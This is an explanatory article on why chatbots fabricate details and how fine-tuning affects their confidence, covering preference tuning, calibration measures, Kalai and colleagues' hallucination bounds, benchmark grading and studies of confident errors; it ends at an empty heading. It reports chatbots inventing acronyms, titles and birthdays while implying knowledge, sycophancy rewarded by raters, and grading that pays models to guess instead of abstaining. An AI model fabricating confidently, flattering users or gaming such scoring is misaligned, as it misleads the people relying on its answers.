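# Confident fabrication and one-sided answers from chatbots, and how fine-tuning shapes them

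## How a chatbot is trained to answer, and what its confidence means

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out written requests in conversation. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the network on text. Chatbots answer a wide range of questions well, but they have two faults that readers cannot easily spot. They sometimes fabricate, which means they give a specific, plausible and false detail, such as a date or a book title, for which the model had no basis. They also sometimes give a one-sided answer to a contested question, presenting only one of the positions that informed people hold. To follow research on either fault, readers need some knowledge of how developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot and what researchers measure as its confidence.

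### From predicting text to answering

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on fine-tuning (Lambert, 2025), gives two models' responses to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both models named George W. Bush, but only one wrote a response that reads as an answer. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, continued past Bush's name to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

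Llama 3.1 405B Base is a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). During this training, the model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which was published with its models and all their training data, reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage and another 100 billion from a mix rich in code, mathematics and question answering. The procedure rewards accurate predictions of the text and does not check whether the text is true. It does not favour answering questions either. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with the same question about Germany, as a quiz might.

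Fine-tuning is everything that developers do to the model afterwards. It usually begins with training on example dialogues, called supervised fine-tuning or SFT. The model still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with good responses. The developers count only errors in the response, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later chatbots, used about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors. Tülu 3 used around a million examples, most of them written by other language models. After this stage, the model answers the 2006 question in one sentence.

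### Preference tuning

The question still has many acceptable answers, such as a bare name, a name with dates, or a name followed by a paragraph on the 2004 election. An example dialogue shows the model one of these answers but not how it compares with the others. Preference tuning trains the model to produce the answers that people, or a second model that predicts people's judgments, rate above the alternatives.

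Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The raters agreed about 73% of the time, so the data reflect a good deal of individual taste. The team put helpfulness to the user first when it collected the training data, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the trained model follows the preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not human values in general.

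The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning pairwise contests into a ranking, converts these comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

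Developers then train a reward model to predict the scores. This is a language model with its final layer changed so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons. The penalty for a comparison is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The reward model learns to favour whatever features correlate with being preferred. These include accuracy, where raters can check it, but also length, tone and agreement with the rater. Favouring agreement may contribute to sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the asker seems to believe or want.

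In the final step the developers tune the chatbot against the reward model. They look for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer and π_ref a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this step. The first term is the average score of the answers the model writes. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting point: the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's own answers and equals zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, and without the penalty the chatbot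 can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal preference tuning therefore reweights the answers the starting model would already have given. Suppose the starting model gives the bare name and the name with dates equally often, and the dated version scores one point higher. If β is 1, the tuned model chooses the dated version over the bare name by about 2.7 to 1, or 73% of the time. If β is 0.1, the same judgments from raters produce a ratio of about 22,000 to 1, and the model almost never gives the bare name.

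Ouyang and colleagues approached this solution by reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the score through the tuned model itself, as β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term containing Z(x). That term is the same for any two answers to one prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on stored pairs of a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*:

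$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each update widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and the updates are largest where the model still ranks the rejected answer higher. Because only the gap matters, the probability of the preferred answer can also fall, as long as that of the rejected answer falls further. Lambert notes that the practical effect of this is not well understood.

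The word "preference" is also now used loosely. Ettinger and colleagues built preference pairs for Olmo 3 by taking the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a related model with 0.6 billion, without a person comparing the two. Most popular open datasets for DPO now come from models in some way, often with a strong model judging the answers.

### Checkable answers, instructions and search

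A program can grade the answers to some questions, so no rater is needed. For the 2006 question, it would check for Bush's name and return a reward of 1 if the name appeared and 0 if not. Developers mostly use mathematics problems with a known result, or programming tasks where the code must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no contrast to learn from, so many developers keep only problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Many also drop the penalty for drifting from the starting point, because a correctness check is harder to exploit than a reward model.

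The order of the stages varies. *Olmo 3* describes training on example dialogues, then DPO, then training on checkable answers. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). Several developers now train separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, then train one final model to imitate them all. "The effect of fine-tuning" can therefore mean quite different things for two chatbots.

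When a user sends a question to a finished model, software adds markers to the conversation to show who is speaking. It usually also puts a system prompt at the start, containing instructions from the operator (the company that runs the product) that the user does not normally see. These may give today's date, correct an unwanted habit or, in Lambert's example, have the chatbot talk like a pirate. The model still works by predicting tokens, continuing the text from the marker that opens its own turn. An operator can change its answers considerably without changing its parameters.

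Fine-tuning can also teach a model to search the web. The model learns to write a request in a fixed format, and other software recognises the request, carries it out and adds the results to the text that the model continues from. The training examples for Olmo 3's conversational version included looking up the contents of scientific papers and details such as their authors, venues and citations. When a model can search, a name or date in its answer may come from a retrieved page or from the parameters alone, and the sentence can read the same either way.

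### Three things called confidence

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a small regional railway opened, and it replies, "The line opened in 1887." Researchers could mean any of three quantities by that answer's confidence.

One is model probability, the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Since this product shrinks as answers grow longer, researchers often take the geometric mean, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, do:

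$$\bar p = \sqrt[T]{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T}$$

Here p_1, p_2 and so on are the probabilities of the answer's *T* tokens. The choice of measure can change the confidence figure considerably. Suppose the first four words of the railway answer have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, and "1887", treated as one token, has 0.40. The product is 0.38, but the geometric mean is 0.82 because the four predictable words raise the average, even though only the year carries the information. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists single-token, whole-sequence and length-normalised versions all under the name of token confidence, so a reported figure means little unless the reader knows which version it is.

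Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds to a reader. "The line opened in 1887" sounds certain, "I believe it was 1887" sounds less so, and a refusal to answer also expresses doubt. Researchers can also ask the chatbot to attach a percentage to its answer or to rate an answer they supply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that users see only the generated text and never the probabilities behind it, so expressed confidence is the only kind most people see. Some methods combine expressed confidence with those probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes reading the model's probabilities for each digit that might begin its stated confidence, and averaging over them.

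The remaining measure of confidence is how much repeated answers to the same question agree. A chatbot normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so its answers can differ. To measure agreement, researchers ask the question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate the share of answers in the largest group. Huang and colleagues drew ten samples per question. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the answers automatically agree. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), repeated sampling took about ten times the computation of a single answer.

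These three quantities can easily differ. If the model gives 1887 a probability of 0.40, 1889 one of 0.35 and 1891 one of 0.25, it may still print "The line opened in 1887" with no sign of doubt, though ten samples would probably include all three years. Training or a system prompt can also make a chatbot add "I'm not certain" to a year that has a probability of 0.97 and appears in every sample. For the 2006 question, the probability is split among "George W. Bush", "President Bush" and "It was Bush", so each wording has a modest probability even though all the answers mean the same thing. All three quantities can also be high when the answer is wrong, as when the model answers 1887 for a railway that opened in 1893.

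### Calibration

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and it determines how much users can trust that confidence. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong.

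The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the share of right answers in each bin, acc(B), with the average confidence there, conf(B):

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a chatbot gives ten answers at 95% confidence and six are right, the gap between its accuracy and its confidence is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35. If it gives ten more at 55% confidence and five are right, the gap in this second bin is 0.05. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE for all twenty is the average of the two gaps, 0.20.

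A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Eleven of the same twenty answers are right, so a model that gave each one 55% confidence would have an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often add AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Here it would be 0.5, which is chance level. ECE also changes with the choice of bins. The Brier score needs no bins because it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It is 0.36 for the ten answers at 95% confidence and would be 0.24 if the model had given them 60%.

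An average over thousands of answers can hide the errors that do the most harm. Software that withholds answers below a confidence threshold will block a wrong year if the model assigns it a probability of 0.40 but show it if the probability is 0.97. Huang and colleagues therefore compare base models with their fine-tuned versions on both ECE and the number of confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model assigns a probability of 0.95 or more.

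All of these measures require judging each answer right or wrong. That is simple when the answer is a president's name or the year a railway opened. It is much harder when the answer is a page of prose with eight true statements and one invented one. On a contested question, there may be no agreed answer against which to check the chatbot's confidence.

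## Fabricated details and why models guess

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, as they report in the *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). A correct answer would have been the Production Guild of Great Britain, and a chatbot that didn't know could honestly have said so. Instead, ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude described a Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, although the initials of that name aren't PGGB. DeepSeek opened with "Of course!" and offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

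All three answers are fabrications. They are specific, plausible and false, and nothing in the question or (as far as anyone can tell) in the training text supports them. Most researchers use the word "hallucination", but their definitions vary. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood. A common alternative, which they discuss in their preprint, counts any output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt, even if it is true. A fabrication is both false and ungrounded. A chatbot that picks a stranger's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries. A correct guess is not a fabrication, but it comes from the same process and deserves no more trust.

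### Myths, stale facts, lies and bullshit

A chatbot that repeats a popular myth learned it from pages that assert it, so cleaner training text would remove the error. When a chatbot invents a meaning for an acronym that its training text never explained, cleaning the text would not supply the right one. These two kinds of error become harder to distinguish once people publish fabrications. Suppose a chatbot invents an opening year for a small railway, a hobbyist copies the year onto a web page, and a later model learns it from there. The later model is repeating a falsehood, but its answer may match the earlier model's fabrication word for word, and only someone with access to the training text could tell which was which.

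An out-of-date answer was once true. If the railway appointed a new director after the model's training text ends, the old director's name is out of date. If asked for the current year's passenger numbers, the model may extend the trend of earlier years and report 412,000 passengers in the same tone as a published figure. That number is a fabrication, because it was never true and no source ever gave it, though it is easy to mistake for a problem of old data.

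A liar asserts something he believes to be false in order to mislead. The PGGB answers give no reason to think that the models had the right expansion and suppressed it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a less clear-cut case. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. By answering, the chatbot implied that it knew the date, though the scatter of its answers suggests that it did not. Whether this comes close to lying depends on whether the model has some internal signal that it doesn't know the date before it gives one.

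The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who is indifferent to whether it is true. The word suits a base model fairly well, since next-token training rewards a likely falsehood as readily as a likely truth. But it describes how sentences are produced rather than a fault in any particular sentence, so it applies equally to a base model's correct statement that Paris is the capital of France. Fine-tuned chatbots fit the word less well because they have shown some sensitivity to the risk of being wrong, even though they still fabricate. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models how heavily a mistake would count, the models declined more questions as the penalty rose, with one exception.

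### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none, so false training text cannot be the only cause of false output.

Their proof begins by comparing writing with judging. Sort every plausible text that a model might produce into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors. A base model gives each text *x* a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in *E*. Now consider an easier-looking task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid: given a text, label it valid or an error. Half the test items are valid texts, as common in the test as they are in the source of the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any base model can take this test without further training. It labels a text valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|,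 where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. Theorem 1 links the two tasks:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The share of errors in what the model writes is at least twice the share of items it mislabels, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The second, δ, measures miscalibration, in a sense explained below.

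The factor of two comes from the two ways the model can mislabel a text. If it labels an error valid, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. If it labels a valid text an error, it generates that text too rarely. A calibrated model still gives its low-probability texts the right total probability, so the missing probability must go to other texts in that group, nearly all of which are errors.

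For example, if one person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no reason to prefer any date. Leaving aside "I don't know" as an answer, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It therefore mislabels all the valid items, which are half the test, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

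The next premise is that some facts follow no pattern. Base models rarely misspell words or forget to close a bracket, because both follow rules and the training text contains millions of examples. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the preprint, compares arbitrary facts to pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to label the photographs "cat" or "dog", but none can learn to label them with each pet's birthday. The Is-It-Valid error on such facts stays high however large the model is.

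The remaining premise is that a base model is calibrated. Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts it rates above 1/|E| and the share of real text that those texts make up. Suppose the model gives them 30% of its probability when they make up 40% of real text. Multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would then improve its predictions, and training that can make this simple adjustment will do so. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor, so δ is zero once changing the factor can no longer improve the predictions.

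This property is much weaker than calibration of a model's answers. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would also have a δ of zero. Because the condition is so weak, even a modestly good text predictor satisfies it, and the theorem therefore applies to more models. A model that always wrote "I don't know" or only recited documents from its training text would make no errors, but it would predict new text poorly. The theorem also implies that a chatbot that never errs on unlearnable facts must have a large δ, which means it no longer matches the distribution of its training text. The confidence it expresses in individual answers may still be accurate.

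### Counting the one-offs

Turning this into a rate requires knowing how many questions fall outside the training text. They can't be counted directly, but their share can be estimated from the text. If a mention of a birthday is removed at random and it was the only mention of that person's birthday, the remaining text gives no grounds for the date. The share of one-off mentions therefore approximates the chance that the next birthday question concerns someone whose birthday the text never gives. This estimator goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues call the share the singleton rate, sr = |S|/N, where *S* is the set of questions that the training data answer exactly once and *N* is the number of training examples.

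For arbitrary facts, they prove that any training method produces, with probability at least 99%, a model for which

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times and 20% of those mentions are one-offs. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. A calibrated base model then gives a false date to at least 18% of birthday questions, provided that people come up in the questions as often as they do in the text. Kalai and colleagues leave out the small corrections and put the figure at 20%. With only 10,000 mentions the third term would exceed 0.9 and the bound would be empty. It is also empty for national capitals, which appear so often that their singleton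 rate is practically zero, and models rarely get those wrong.

The one-off facts indicate how many questions the model has not seen, but the model need not err on the one-offs themselves. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data, including the one-offs. On questions it has never seen, it abstains as often as the source of the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate in the birthday example is at most 20.1%, so the lower bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

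The construction also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. From such text, a model learns how often writers decline to answer a given question, but not to decline when its own training text lacked the answer.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version of the bound that did not cover questions or abstentions. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested it on very simple models whose training data they could control. They trained each model to predict each item in a record from the item before it, using 10,000 film records, and varied how often records repeated. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Errors rose only half as fast as one-off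 records, which the bound allows because miscalibration rose too.

Miao and Kearns then worsened calibration on purpose. They fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training T5-Small, its rate of false output fell by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition raised the rate, while early repetition lowered it by 8–10%. Worsening calibration can therefore reduce fabrication, as the theory predicts, but the effect depends heavily on the model and on when the examples are repeated.

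Poor calibration alone doesn't prevent falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove under the earlier paper's assumptions that any model, calibrated or not, will very probably produce falsehoods if it makes statements absent from its training data. On this view, repetition works by pushing a model back towards statements in its training data.

These proofs assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for much else. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They suppose that some unseen statements, such as the formula of a possible new material, have a middling chance of being true, between α and β. For each false statement of this kind, a model would then produce between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β) true ones on average.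 If the chance is one half, that is one falsehood per discovery. When they trained models on materials and DNA data with more one-off facts, the models also made more correct discoveries. A developer who removed one-off facts to prevent invented birthdays might therefore lose some good guesses in chemistry.

### Invented references

Invented references are among the best-known fabrications, though by this reasoning references should be fairly safe. Authors publicise their work, so a title tends to recur on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers, and few titles should appear only once. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT got the university right but gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine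 Learning" and the year as 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007.

Kalai and colleagues point out that their bound is a minimum error rate, so a high error rate on well-covered facts doesn't contradict it. They suggest that models may instead invent references because they are poorly suited to the task. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text.

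The *Nature* article includes a proof that models make errors when they cannot represent a distinction they need. Its example is a trigram model, an older kind of program that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", the program uses only "out of" to predict what follows. It cannot distinguish the sentence that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind", so if the two sentences are equally common it gets at least half of them wrong. More training text would not help. Newer models have similar trouble counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, because it processes tokens rather than letters.

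The explanation is less complete for references. Trigram models' errors can be traced to missing information and letter-counting errors to the tokens, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure what a network loses when it stores titles. Dissertations may also be mentioned less often than the argument about publicity assumes, in which case the singleton bound might apply to Kalai's dissertation after all. Without counting mentions in the training text, nobody can say which explanation is right for a particular invented title.

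### Grading that rewards a guess

Everything so far concerns base models. Fine-tuning can teach a model to decline questions, and Kalai and colleagues accept that it reduces fabrication. They attribute much of the remaining fabrication to how developers grade their models.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best candidate has a probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever *q* is above zero. A model that guessed the birthdays of 1,000 strangers would score about 2.7 points on average and give about 997 false dates, yet it would still rank above a model that declined every question.

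Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors may get 5 or 6.

Tests of two OpenAI models show what accuracy scores leave out. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They ran the test once with the questions alone and once with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

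| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini is 4.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would rank it higher. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score on the bare questions reflected its willingness to abstain rather than a lack of knowledge. In a similar comparison that OpenAI published in 2025, o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and the newer model 26%.

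Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard in which models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject this change too.

The mathematics of this argument is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that such grading explains why chatbots fabricate. Kalai and colleagues show how benchmarks award points and argue that developers choose data, methods and models with those points in mind, but they don't trace any particular model's fabrications to a leaderboard. Such grading would encourage fabrication most directly through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where an all-or-nothing reward changes the model's parameters. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though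 it declined most SimpleQA questions, which lowered its accuracy. Developers can thus resist the incentive to guess. They can also change it by deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

### Whether a model can tell that it lacks grounds

Better grading helps only if a model can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it cannot. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, a reply to the preprint, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that it can't. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all chatbots, must always produce a next token, so in their view it never chooses between answering and holding back. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a statement is true. Where the training text has little on a subject, the model has little to guide it and produces something that fits the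 expected form, such as a biography of a nonexistent scholar or a reference to an article nobody wrote. A model can learn to write "I don't know", but they hold that this is one more pattern, triggered by a question's resemblance to earlier cues rather than by missing knowledge.

The Licensing Oracle is a program, separate from the model, that checks each proposed answer against a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, every answer that passed the check was correct. Its developers report that without the check, the model kept giving false answers even after prompting or fine-tuning had made it aware that it could abstain.

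Kalai and colleagues agree with Ackermann and Emanuilov that a well-trained base model must produce errors, but they disagree about what can happen afterwards. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never fabricates: it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which compares explanations of hallucination, includes a stronger impossibility claim, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match every computable truth on every input. This proof rules out a model that is always right, but still allows for one that often declines to answer.

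The requirement to produce a token does little to explain why models guess, because "I don't know" is made of tokens too. The Licensing Oracle shows that a program with access to the right answers can block wrong ones, which is useful in fields with a reliable database. It doesn't show that the model itself lacks any signal that an answer is wrong. Answering that question calls for looking inside the model.

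*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) examined a model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into many separate directions, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. Some directions responded when the model recognised the name of an athlete or a film, and others when it did not. The researchers artificially strengthened these directions to test whether they affected the model's behaviour. This could make the model refuse questions about names it recognised, or invent attributes for unknown names that it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

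The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions they found also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that next-token training already produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and that fine-tuning connected this signal to refusing. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing inside a transformer represents its lack of knowledge.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but internal features that respond to known names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress the refusal and allow an answer. This suggests how a fabrication can occur. A review of the paper gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact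 the user wants.

The signal, then, registers whether a name is familiar, not whether the model has the answer. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference with a later experiment on a small Google model. When prompted in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its name-recognition features worked on this false belief just as it did on true ones. Dissertation titles may be vulnerable for a similar reason, since a model can have seen an author's name many times and the title rarely, but nobody has traced the signals behind the titles invented for Kalai's dissertation.

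A statistical signal is enough for useful abstention if it correlates with being right, even if, as Ackermann and Emanuilov could fairly reply, familiarity is just another name for the density of text. The SimpleQA results give a rough test of that correlation. Given only the questions, GPT-5-mini attempted 36.8% and got 43% of those right. Telling it to guess added answers to a further 61.7% of the questions but raised the share of all questions it got right by only 5.8 percentage points. About one in eleven of the additional answers was correct, so the model had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, and it had done so without an external database of answers.

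Training can strengthen the effect. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained to follow a stated risk threshold fabricated less on hard mathematics problems as the threshold rose. The signal is still unreliable, however. GPT-5-mini was allowed to decline any question, but 57% of the answers it gave were wrong.

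## What fine-tuning does to a model's confidence

When a model assigns a low probability to its answer, that can be a sign that the answer is wrong. On short factual questions, this sign is fairly reliable for base models but often unreliable for fine-tuned ones. Huang and colleagues put 22,267 questions to five base models and to the fine-tuned versions their developers released. The models came from Mistral, Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen), and had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

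### Confident errors before and after tuning

More than half of the questions asked for a single fact about a person, film, book or place, with answers from the public database Wikidata. Quiz enthusiasts wrote the rest. Each model gave its most likely answer, and a program marked it right if it contained any accepted name for the correct answer. As before, confident errors are wrong answers whose average token probability is 0.95 or more.

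| Model | Confident errors, base → tuned | Increase | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

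Tuned models gave two to four times as many answers, right or wrong, with confidence of 0.95 or above, which explains part of the increase. Those answers were also less reliable. A calibrated model would get at most 5% of them wrong, a standard that all five base models met and none of the tuned ones did. Calibration error rose in every pair, by as much as 15.5 times in Mistral Nemo.

The tuned Mistral 7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a probability of 0.992, and the tuned Qwen3 8B placed the Battle of Waterloo in France with a probability of 0.989. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false, so the grading program rarely mistook a right answer for a confident error. Most were mix-ups between related things. In 44%, the model gave something closely related to the right answer, such as Ian Fleming for John le Carré, and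 in 32% it gave a more prominent example of the same kind, such as Saskatoon for Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan. Only 9% were plausible names or numbers given when the model had apparently learned nothing about the subject, such as 1851 instead of 1949 for the founding of the University of San Diego. The counts therefore include confident errors of all kinds, only some of which are fabrications.

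Asking again does not expose most of these errors. When the models answered again at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral 7B's confident errors and 72.3% of Qwen3 8B's persisted. Huang and colleagues quote the Mistral figure for tuned models generally. The correct answer appeared in no more than about 7% of the new samples. Disagreement among repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models, but only 0.51, almost exactly chance, in tuned models.

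### The chat format and the stages of training

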